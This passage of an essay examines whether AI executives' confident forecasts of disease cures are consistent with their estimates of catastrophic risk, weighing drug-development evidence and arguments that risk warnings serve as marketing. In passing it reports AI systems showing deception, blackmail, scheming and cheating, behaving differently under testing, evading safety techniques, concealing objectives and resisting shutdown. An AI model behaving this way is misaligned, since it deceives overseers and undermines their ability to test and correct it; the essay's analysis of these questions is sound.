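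The bound is informative only for confident speakers. If "maybe" means 30%, the speaker could still put the risk of catastrophe as high as 70%. Financial Express quotes Amodei as saying in a November 2026 video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". "Will" is strong and "I think" softens it, so suppose he meant 80%. To be 80% sure about all four diseases, he would have to be at least 80% sure about each. He would need to be about 95% sure about each if the four were independent, but they aren't, because the same AI would be working on all of them.

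The argument also works for people who won't give a single number. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 1% to 50%. If it is 50%, the chance of a cure is at most 50%, so the bottom of their range for a cure can't be higher than 50%. In general, the bottom of that range can't be higher than 100% minus the top of their range for catastrophe. If "nobody can know" means that the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 100%, their range for a cure has to start at 0.

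Whether uncertainty about catastrophe is consistent with confidence about benefits depends on the top of the range of risk estimates, not its width. The physician Vinay Prasad writes that it is hard to know whether the chance of AI launching nuclear weapons or releasing smallpox is 10%, 1% or less than 0.00001%. Those figures differ by a factor of at least a million, but the highest is 10%. Someone who gave the same range for catastrophe as a whole could be 90% confident of a cure without contradicting himself. (Prasad himself is sceptical about cures too.) An executive can therefore consistently be confident about benefits and unsure of the exact risk, as long as he is willing to say that the risk is small.

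### Amodei's 25%

In September 2025 an interviewer at a summit in Washington asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so he was probably dividing the possibilities very roughly.

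His estimate has changed little over the years. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he said there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI would go wrong. According to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the transcript of a Bloomberg interview, he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of civilizational collapse. But he may not have been estimating the same thing each time. Mint paraphrases "really, really badly" as covering threats to human existence, the destabilization of society and severe misuse of AI, so the 25% may include outcomes well short of catastrophe.

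Suppose that AI has a 90% chance of ending these diseases by 2036 if things go well, and no chance if they go badly. The unconditional forecast is then 90% of 75%, or 67.5%. This is still an astonishing claim about medicine, but it leaves almost one chance in three that the diseases will remain. With a 10% chance of things going badly, the bottom of the range in the Bloomberg summary, the forecast would be 81%. With the original 25% chance, it would be 75% even if success were certain when things went well.

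These results depend on some assumptions:

- The two forecasts cover the same period. Amodei gave no date for his 25%. If half of the danger comes after 2036, only 12.5% comes before, and the forecast rises to about 79%.
- A bad outcome prevents the cure. Extinction does, as long as "relics of the past" means that there are people left who don't have cancer. A dictatorship that controlled powerful AI might well cure cancer, though. If the chance of a cure is 30% when things go badly, the forecast is 75%.
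- There is no disappointing future without cures. If a third of Amodei's 75% belongs there, the forecast falls to 45%.

Researchers might also cure a disease in 2033, before a catastrophe in 2035, so B has to describe the world in 2036, not the moment of discovery.

Making both changes that favour a cure raises the forecast to 82.5%. So Amodei's estimate of the danger is compatible with thinking that the diseases will probably be gone in ten years, but hard to reconcile with being nearly certain of it. We can do this calculation only because he has stated his estimate of the risk. For a speaker who hasn't, we would have only the ceiling.

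### "If we do this right"

A conditional forecast describes what happens if some condition holds, without giving the likelihood of that condition. It therefore doesn't limit how likely the speaker can think catastrophe is. A speaker can be 95% sure that AI will bring cures if all goes well and still think that something will probably go wrong.

Two executives could both say "if we do this right, cancer will be gone by 2036" and both be 95% confident in that claim. If one thinks there is a 90% chance that we will do it right, his overall forecast is 85.5%. If the other puts that chance at 20%, his overall forecast is 19%. A patient deciding how much hope to have, or a legislator deciding how worried to be, would want to know which of the two was speaking but can't tell from the sentence.

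Amodei often uses such conditions. In 2024 he set out to describe a world where "everything goes right", and at Davos he said that a century of biology could take five or ten years "if we really get this A.I. stuff right". In the Bloomberg interview he promised a century of medical progress "if we can get through this", and added "and I think we will". The listener learns from this that he expects the condition to be met, but not how confident he is.

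In the 2026 video he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", but his sentence about the four diseases, as Financial Express quotes it, has no condition. A sympathetic listener might apply the "if" to both statements, though journalists often don't. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, for example, has no "if" in its title.

"Less than a decade" also omits a second condition, that powerful AI must arrive first. In the 2024 essay, the five to ten years began only at that point, which Amodei thought could come as early as 2026 or much later. The new period begins now, yet he told the health news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. For the diseases to be gone by late 2036, that pace would have to start almost immediately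 if the work takes ten years, or by about 2031 if it takes five.

Conditions are more useful when someone can check whether they have been met. With "if AI can do a biologist's whole job by 2028", people could see if the condition wasn't met. "If we do this right" is so vague that a speaker whose predicted cure never arrived could always say that somebody hadn't done it right.

### Is there better evidence for the cures?

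A speaker might accept all of this and still defend being confident about cures while saying little about catastrophe, on the grounds that there is evidence for cures and none for catastrophe. The bound would still hold, but he would have a good reason for the difference.

His best example would be AlphaFold. According to the AI publication Transformer, DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body in July 2021, after researchers had taken about 50 years to do half of that work by hand. But this was one of the most tractable problems in biology. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a huge collection of clean, standardized structures, and biologists already knew how to check its answers. No such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases.

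People have also declared problems in this field solved too early. Dattani and Trefethen, in *Will AI solve medicine?*, quote a blog post by Claus Wilke about papers that gave the impression researchers had solved protein docking by 2003 and enzyme design by 2008. Both are still active areas of research.

Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle with "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". His case is mainly an argument about how discovery works. He thinks that a few breakthroughs, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that a small number of talented people tend to make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He infers that a vast supply of intelligence would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, and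 so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He says that his list of the resulting cures doesn't come from a rigorous method.

He supports the entry on cancer by noting that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he thinks puts us on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, death rates would fall by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. If AI brought about the 100-year decline in a decade, it would be a historic achievement, but about one in eight of today's cancer deaths would still happen. He thought reductions of 95% or more seemed possible, which would take nearly 150 years at 2% a year. The trend fits his 2024 phrase, "most cancer", better than "relics of the past".

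So far, AI has helped more with finding drug candidates than with producing approved drugs. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said at Davos that AI was cutting drug discovery from years to months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) reports that Novartis researchers used AI to design 15 million possible compounds for Huntington's disease, then made about 60 of them. But in August 2026, Transformer could find no drug on the market that anyone had labelled as discovered by AI, even though investors and companies had put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Recursion is one of the best-known companies in the field, but none of the compounds it found with AI had won approval by September 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A Recursion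 spokesperson put the whole industry's failure rate at 90%.

Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, replied on X to Amodei's forecast two days after the video came out, according to IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026). He wrote, "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely" (quoted in Kalinic, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*). Ricks said the map of biology was "still largely a blank page" and that randomized trials in people took longest. He was excited about AI in medicine but expected steady, gradual progress.

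Ricks might want to play down a possible rival, since Anthropic has started looking for drugs of its own, but Lilly's heavy investment in AI also gives him good reason to hope that Amodei is right. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare* reports that Lilly has opened what it believes is the most powerful supercomputer in the industry, and that it and Nvidia have committed $1 billion to a joint laboratory. Ricks had also expressed his doubts months before the video. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he called AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology and chemistry.

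In Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said "That's complete BS" about a claim he had heard from an unnamed tech leader, that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. Kalinic presents the remark as part of the reaction to Amodei's video, but Leiden made it earlier. Vertex had already tried about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds, and none of them had produced a working drug on its own.

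Amodei could answer that Vertex tested the tools available at the time, while he is forecasting a "virtual biologist" that will design and run experiments as well as analyse data. That is fair, but by the same reasoning AlphaFold isn't much evidence for his forecast, because it is also much narrower than the AI he has in mind.

The dispute is largely about testing. NDTV puts drug development at 10 to 12 years, most of it for trials and reviews. Kalinic repeats an X user's figure of 14 years, the average time from first human test to approval for the 20 most recently approved drugs. If either figure is roughly right and development doesn't speed up, a drug that reaches patients in 2036 would have to be in development already.

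Amodei expects trials to speed up. He argues that they are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a really effective drug might need about a year from start to finish. According to Transformer, Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, disagrees. She points out that a drug that is more likely to work doesn't take less time to prove, and that finding out whether patients stay in remission for five years takes five years. The COVID vaccines are also a favourable example, because in a pandemic enough people fall ill within months to show whether a vaccine works. Proving that a treatment prevents Alzheimer's would take far longer, unless researchers can find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the disease.

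There is less evidence for catastrophe, but there is some. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating. He describes training them as closer to growing something than building it, and warns that they can behave differently in tests than elsewhere. He infers that highly intelligent and persistent systems that people can't reliably control might threaten humanity. However, he rejects the claim that first principles show this to be inevitable or even probable, because neat stories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong. Nobody has found a way to measure the risk, but he concludes that it has "a measurable probability".

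Much like his argument for cures, this one starts from something small that people have observed and reasons towards something enormous that future AI might do. But medicine has long records of how often drugs fail, how long trials take and how fast death rates fall, and these justify more precise forecasts about cures than about catastrophe. Most of these records suggest that the cures will take longer than a decade. An executive who followed the evidence would be more specific about medicine than about extinction, and much less optimistic about medicine than Amodei was in the video.

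### Events without precedent

Some people would say that nobody can give a probability for an event that has never happened. On this view, Hassabis was right to refuse to give Fridman a p(doom), and anyone who gives one is making it up.

But the end of disease has never happened either. People have wiped out smallpox but not cancer or mental illness, and no generation has done a century's worth of biology in ten years. Any single cure would resemble earlier ones, so a doctor could reasonably estimate the chance of a better leukaemia drug by 2036, but those precedents don't help much with a forecast that nearly all the major diseases will end together. A catastrophe would also involve familiar things, such as dangerous viruses, weapons and failures of control.

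Prasad's post shows that people can reason about unprecedented events. He says the probability of disaster is hard to know, and then argues that it is low. He writes that, to kill everyone, AI would have to make a virus deadlier and more contagious, and also stop it from evolving into something milder, as COVID did with Omicron. Whether or not he is right about the biology, this is a reason to lower an estimate, and someone else could offer a reason to raise it. He is just as wary of medical promises, and recalls Francis Collins promising that doctors would be using genomics to choose blood pressure pills by 2015.

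The one real difference between the two cases is that medicine can build up a record of smaller successes before it cures every disease, but nobody could keep a record of human extinctions. The lack of past extinctions is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than the lack of past cures for Alzheimer's is about how hard Alzheimer's is to cure. This is a good reason to be unsure about catastrophe, but not a reason to think it unlikely, and a speaker can be confident about the cures only if he thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

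The bound also works without numbers, which answers the more modest version of the objection, that rough comparisons are fine but numbers suggest a precision nobody has. Anyone who thinks the end of disease by 2036 is more likely than not must think a catastrophe by then is less likely than not, and can say so.

### Three ways to restore consistency

A speaker whose forecasts are inconsistent could reconcile them by hedging the benefits. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares, says only that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. In 2024 Amodei warned readers that everything in his essay "could very easily be wrong". But someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe may be as high as 50% has to admit that the chance of a cure may be no higher than 50%. Saying "could" isn't enough, because it covers any chance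 from 1% to 99%.

He could also state the risk as a range, like the 10–20% chance of extinction that Geoffrey Hinton has given, according to Axios, or as an upper limit, like "less than one in ten". Describing the risk in words is better than silence but less precise. When Pichai told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", he might have meant 5% or 40%. It helps to give both forecasts together, for example "I think there's a two in three chance that these diseases are gone by 2036, and up to a one in four chance that AI goes terribly wrong". Amodei gave both sides in a single answer in September 2025, but people who saw only the clip about diseases a year later heard only about the benefits.

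A speaker could also make both forecasts conditional, saying that powerful AI could end most cancer within ten years if people keep control of it and could kill everyone if they don't. Amodei's two essays, read together, come close to this. This position is consistent and easier to state than a probability, but it is the least informative of the three because it leaves out how likely people are to keep control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that "our odds are good" if we act decisively and carefully. To know how worried he is, a reader would also need to know how likely he thinks we are to act that way.

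## What else could explain the asymmetry?

An executive can be precise about cures and vague about catastrophe without rationalizing. He may be stating a goal when he talks about cures, or he may worry about how people would react to a frightening number. Journalists may have cut his frank remarks about the danger. He may think catastrophe is very unlikely, or he may be optimistic about everything. Each of these explanations predicts something that rationalization doesn't, so evidence can count for or against it. Other critics reject the idea that silence about the danger helps AI companies, and think the warnings serve as marketing.

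### Aims and forecasts

A difference in tone could arise without any bias, because "We will cure cancer" can express a goal rather than a forecast. A coach who says before a match that her team will win is also stating a goal, and nobody would call her inconsistent for declining to estimate the chance that one of her players breaks a leg. Executives have no similar statement to make about extinction, because nobody is trying to cause it.

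Some of what AI leaders say fits this reading. Hassabis gave no date when he told his staff that AI could help cure diseases like cancer. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world realize AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers", according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders present both as aims, which they can state without estimating how likely either outcome is.

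An aim doesn't need a date, and if it has one, the date is a deadline that the person who set it can say how he will meet. Isomorphic, for example, hoped to get its cancer drugs into clinical trials by the end of 2026, and Hassabis, who runs the company, can push for a trial to start. But he can't schedule the end of all disease, because that depends on regulators and thousands of other laboratories. When Amodei said that cancer and three other kinds of illness would be relics of the past in less than a decade, he added "I think", which people say about predictions and hardly ever about goals.

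An interviewer could settle whether an executive was stating an aim or making a forecast by asking how likely the cure is. He will defend the date if it was a forecast, but if it was an aim, he can say that he has no idea and means to try.

### The effects of a dire forecast

An honest speaker might keep a forecast to himself because of how people would react to it. Some listeners may decide that precautions are useless if he says catastrophe is likely, or unnecessary if he says the risk is 1%. A government might hear that AI could destroy its enemies and try to build it first. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature claimed that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report this claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, but they doubt that such talk has the effects critics ascribe to it. An executive who agreed with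 the editorial would still have a decent reason to keep his p(doom) private.

An executive who kept quiet about catastrophe to avoid a race would have the same reason to be careful with hopeful claims. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a Harvard audience in November 2024 that a lead of even a few months over China could be "a very, very profound advantage". That month he also wrote in the Economist that AI could transform human wealth and well-being, and that the mere possibility "demands that we pursue it". Lovely's essay in Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, quotes both remarks. Promises on that scale give a government at least as good a reason to race as warnings do. So does Hassabis's forecast of a change ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. An executive trying to avoid a race would not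 say such things in public, though he might tell regulators in private how worried he was.

Fear of violence is a better reason for treating the two kinds of forecast differently. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* mentions a Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. It often isn't clear which technology such protesters object to, and nobody has shown that an executive's p(doom) provoked either attack. Still, an executive could reasonably fear that giving a p(doom) of, say, 20% would persuade somebody that violence was self-defence, and no forecast about Alzheimer's carries that risk. But an executive who stays silent for safety could give that reason instead of saying that nobody can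 know.

### What interviewers and editors choose

Most people hear AI leaders through clips and headlines, which often drop the "perhaps" from a forecast about cures. If editors also tend to cut remarks about danger, they could create an asymmetry that the speaker never intended. Full transcripts and leaders' own essays would then be more balanced than the coverage. Lovely gives one supporting example. Pichai told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI, but the remark was largely buried in "Overtime", a paywalled section.

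Editors usually have good reason to keep the frightening parts, though. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that talk of extinction benefits media companies, because it sounds dramatic and because people tend to think pessimists are intelligent and optimists are naive. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains about the coverage in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Jones writes that journalists repeated estimates of 10%, 20% or even 30% and seldom asked what they were based on. Neither piece measured coverage, but if they are roughly right, editors would be very unlikely to cut an executive's p(doom).

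Editing also explains some kinds of asymmetry better than others. An editor can cut a topic, making a leader seem to raise it less often than he does, but can't easily turn a percentage into "non-zero". Hassabis declined to give Fridman a number in a long conversation with a published transcript, so editing can't explain that.

### Low estimates and sunny temperaments

An executive who thinks the risk is one in a million has little reason to bring it up, and can call it tiny if asked. Several have said roughly that. Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing us all was "overhyped", according to Obsolete. Other executives' views are less clear. Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of generative AI "will astound us all" and didn't mention extinction. He may think the risk is negligible, or that a shareholder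 letter is the wrong place to discuss it. When Apple's Tim Cook was asked about extinction on *Good Morning America* in 2023, he called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

A low estimate of the risk therefore explains Bezos well and may explain Jassy. It doesn't explain a leader who says nobody can know, because if he believed catastrophe was very unlikely, saying so would be more accurate and better for his company. It fits Hassabis especially poorly, since he signed a statement ranking the risk with nuclear war. And a leader who sincerely believes the risk is low could still be biased by wishful thinking.

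A stranger possibility is that some people expect AI to replace humanity and don't mind. Lovely cites several independent sources who say that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could kill us all but calls attempts to prevent it "speciesist". The AI researcher Krueger told Canadian MPs that some people in the industry want to usher in AI as a new species, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Someone who saw extinction as progress might not think to warn anyone about it. This can't explain the reticence of Hassabis or Amodei, who both describe extinction as a danger.

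Optimism is a more ordinary explanation. People who found companies presumably expect to succeed where most others fail, and they may expect the same of their technology. If they are optimists in general, they should also be overconfident where optimism doesn't profit them, such as about elections, a rival's product or how long a kitchen renovation will take. Jones recalls that in 2004 Bill Gates expected spam to be gone in two years, and that about 15 years ago Musk expected a man to walk on Mars within ten. These famous failed forecasts are weak evidence of general optimism, because Gates's company sold email software and Musk's builds rockets, so both men also had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

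An optimist should also say that things will turn out fine, not that the outcome is unknowable. Musk sets very optimistic deadlines for Mars, yet he has put the chance that AI goes bad at 10–20%. Temperament also shouldn't change much over a few years. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said "I think it's going to be great". He had seen much more of the technology by then and may honestly have changed his mind, but an optimistic temperament doesn't explain both remarks.

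*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that personality is the cause. It compares two documents that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published within weeks of each other. Both men say they are not prophets but then make prophecies, and both concede that there are risks but don't let this affect the rest of their argument. The paper argues that if personality were the cause, two leaders with such different public personalities would have written less similar texts. It attributes the similarity to their companies' shared position, and adds that telling the same story can be a rational strategy in a young industry. However, two documents are a small sample, and people who have long moved in the same circles may simply believe the same things.

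### The case that warnings sell

The argument so far has assumed that an executive protects his company by keeping quiet about catastrophe, but many critics believe that talking about it promotes the company. If they are right, Hassabis is giving up free advertising when he refuses to state a p(doom), and Amodei's 25% is the statement that needs explaining.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that reports on automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives draw attention away from the harm their products do now by talking about the harm they might do later, and he considers this tactic new. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to ask for more research, an approach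 other industries copied. Even the nuclear industry never used talk of future harm as a distraction and always played down the risk of accidents.

His main example is the European Union's AI Act. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, all of which could have led to expensive rules. Musk and others then called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who called for it observed it. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and in the following months she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked than that they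 planned this in a secret meeting.

The order of events fits his account, but it fits others too. As he says, official documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society, but ChatGPT appeared after both and changed many people's ideas of what AI might do. Von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker Act to help European companies. A company may also break its own moratorium in good faith, because stopping alone gains it nothing if its rivals carry on. Krueger described this way of thinking to the MPs as "If we don't do it, somebody else will".

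Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of extinction can benefit a technology company. It makes the product sound powerful and work on it sound important, which helps with publicity and recruitment and attracts investors. It can also bring favourable regulation, either because only large companies can afford to comply with burdensome rules or because a company can call for rules on future superintelligence while avoiding rules on its current products. These benefits don't depend on the speaker's motive, so even academics who warn about extinction with the best intentions may be promoting the companies.

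Academic critics have several names for this kind of warning. Luccioni and LaCroix call it an inverted moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panics, politicians and newspapers stir up outrage against a marginal group. Here, the leaders of AI companies raise the alarm about their own products, and they vouch for the technology's power when they say it could destroy civilization. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people face now. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

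Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a milder claim that is easier to defend. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his former colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies that a warning can be true and still be an advertisement, "intentional or not". If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, it can surely deal with your emails. This argument doesn't question executives' sincerity. It also means that a benefit to the company is not evidence of why somebody spoke.

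Companies can get publicity by restricting a product. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, then released it, and the only result was more curiosity about the company, according to The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in widely used software. Fast Company reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and that OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own. Altman may have been copying the tactic or may have found that the danger was real.

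The Straits Times column also cites studies, some from the 1940s, in which arguments that admitted their own weaknesses were more persuasive to sceptical audiences. That seems a plausible account of how a modest admission works, but most salesmen would be reluctant to try it with a weakness as large as the possibility that their product might kill the customer.

### Did companies invent the danger, and do they gain from it?

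Krueger told the MPs that it was "demonstrably false" to call the idea of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had worried about it for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Altman's 2015 warning also came before he had an AI company to promote. This disproves the claim that companies made the idea up, but it doesn't show why they repeat it now. Krueger conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

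Lovely's more damaging objection is that if fear of extinction is good for technology companies, the biggest of them should be spreading it. When he wrote, about two years after the release of ChatGPT, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only current leader of a big one who had said explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity. Huang was telling people there was nothing to worry about while Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might do harm.

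Company documents show a similar pattern. Saeri and colleagues estimate that only 0.4% of the 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledge that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities, though the margin of error extends to about 3%. Most companies that build general-purpose AI also choose not to acknowledge this, even though doing so could serve as advertising.

A critic can answer that companies want different things. A young laboratory has to persuade investors that its future product will be worth more than anything it sells today, and a frightening forecast might help. Microsoft already has products and customers to protect. It can even have interests on both sides of the same question. A paper on open-source AI, quoted in a reader's comment on Lovely's essay, describes how GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, argued against regulating open models while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that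 the most powerful models shouldn't be open at all. This is a good answer, but it abandons the claim that talking about risk serves the industry as a whole.

The comparison with tobacco is awkward for the critics. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically minimized the risks of their products. If companies have found for decades that denial is profitable, it would be odd for AI companies to find alarm more profitable, unless AI is different. Perhaps it is, because the same ability makes an AI system both dangerous and useful. Causing more cancer doesn't make a cigarette better, but an AI system that can break into a bank's computers is probably also good at writing software.

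Marketing could explain only some warnings, though. Saying that criminals would love a model because it is so capable flatters the model, but saying that it may hide its goals from its developer does not, because customers want software that does what they tell it. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that the company's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If marketing explained risk talk, companies would warn mainly about powerful tools in the wrong hands and would say little about losing control of them.

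Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The argument rests on claims that such talk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each of these four claimed effects, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

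Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused the rise. They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. On the claim that companies use warnings to steer discussion, they cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would be unlikely to do that.

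Their paper has limits. One of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the critics aren't the only ones with an interest. The paper dates from January 2025, before the share sales that Serazio has in mind. Where they find no evidence for a causal step, they show only that critics haven't proved it, not that it is false.

Regulation gives a clearer test, because the critics' theory has two versions that predict different things. In the first, AI companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, so they should support such rules when somebody proposes them. But in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, which counts against this version. In the second, companies talk about the future to avoid any rules at all, which fits their opposition to the bill.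 But SB 1047 was about catastrophic risk, the same topic that was supposed to distract lawmakers from regulating. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that scaring politicians is a dangerous way to avoid regulation.

Warnings also provoke opposition. Anthropic's prospectus says its executives' statements and positions have already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico report. The company fears investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa problems for employees. The investor Gavin Baker has also criticized Amodei. In a March 2026 NBC poll, 57% of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Fast Company partly blames executives' gloomy messages, though people also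 dislike AI for its effects on jobs and its energy use.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, so a harm that appears there needn't be large. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also lists failing to take a position as a risk, so silence could hurt it too. And Anthropic's worst quarrel with the government, in which the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, began when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal may have hurt the company, but it isn't evidence that forecasting extinction would.

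### Which way does a speaker's interest run?

Commercial incentives could also explain the asymmetry, and they differ by company. Nvidia sells chips to anyone building AI, so Huang gains nothing from a panic that might close data centres. Anthropic's reputation rests on safety, so a speech about AI's risks can win it a cautious customer, even if it also loses the company a government contract.

How much a company says about risk also depends on its audience. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Mint. An advertisement that gave risks that much space would be very odd. But the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to sell shares commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. Warning investors also protects the company. The founders' letter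 in the same filing presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. An investor who believes that has a reason to buy, whereas a hospital choosing software would probably prefer not to read about models that resist shutdown.

Companies' interests also change over time. Lovely argues that founders who had always expected enormous benefits and enormous dangers began to stress the benefits as their companies grew and they came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. Altman's September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction. By then, Lovely thinks, AI companies no longer needed warnings of doomsday to attract money or engineers, if they ever had. The Straits Times column, from 2026, says that Altman and his peers have moved on to warning about lost jobs and cyberattacks. Companies can offer to help with both, so these warnings are easier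 to use in marketing than warnings about extinction.

Anyone testing an executive's candor therefore first has to establish what the executive stood to gain by speaking to that audience in that year. Hassabis's refusal to give a figure for the risk of extinction is suspicious if a figure would have hurt Google with regulators in 2025, but mildly to his credit if it would have made Google's AI sound more impressive. A critic who skips this step can dismiss every warning as advertising and every silence as a cover-up, so nothing an executive says could count in his favour.

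Readers have to be just as careful. People who believe the warnings and dismiss the promises often argue that no company would admit such a thing about its own product unless it were true. That argument assumes that the admission hurts the company, which is the point in dispute. People who believe the promises and dismiss the warnings as hype have a position that is harder to defend, because promising a cure for cancer promotes a product at least as well as warning about the end of the world. Luccioni and LaCroix are suspicious of both, as is Jones, which is at least consistent. A reader who takes Amodei's 25% as a confession and his 75% as advertising needs better evidence for the first figure than for the second, which is what critics demand of the executives.

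## Do people use uncertainty as an excuse?

Many people use uncertainty as an excuse, at least in experiments where doing so saves them money. This matters because rationalization is a plausible alternative to the innocent explanations only if sincere people are prone to it. Economists and psychologists have tested for this tendency by giving people a reason to prefer one answer and checking whether they then treat the same uncertainty differently. The average effects are mostly modest, and some well-known findings are disputed.

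### Risk as a reason not to give

The economist Exley's 2016 paper, *Excusing selfishness in charitable giving*, offers the closest parallel to an executive who doubts selectively. Exley asked 100 Stanford undergraduates to choose between money for themselves and money for the American Red Cross. She paid out one randomly chosen decision per student, so they had a reason to choose what they really wanted.

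Exley began by measuring how much each student valued a donation to the Red Cross. The students chose between $10 for themselves and a donation that rose in steps from nothing to $30. The median student switched to the donation at $16, so Exley treated a $16 donation as worth the same to that student as keeping $10.

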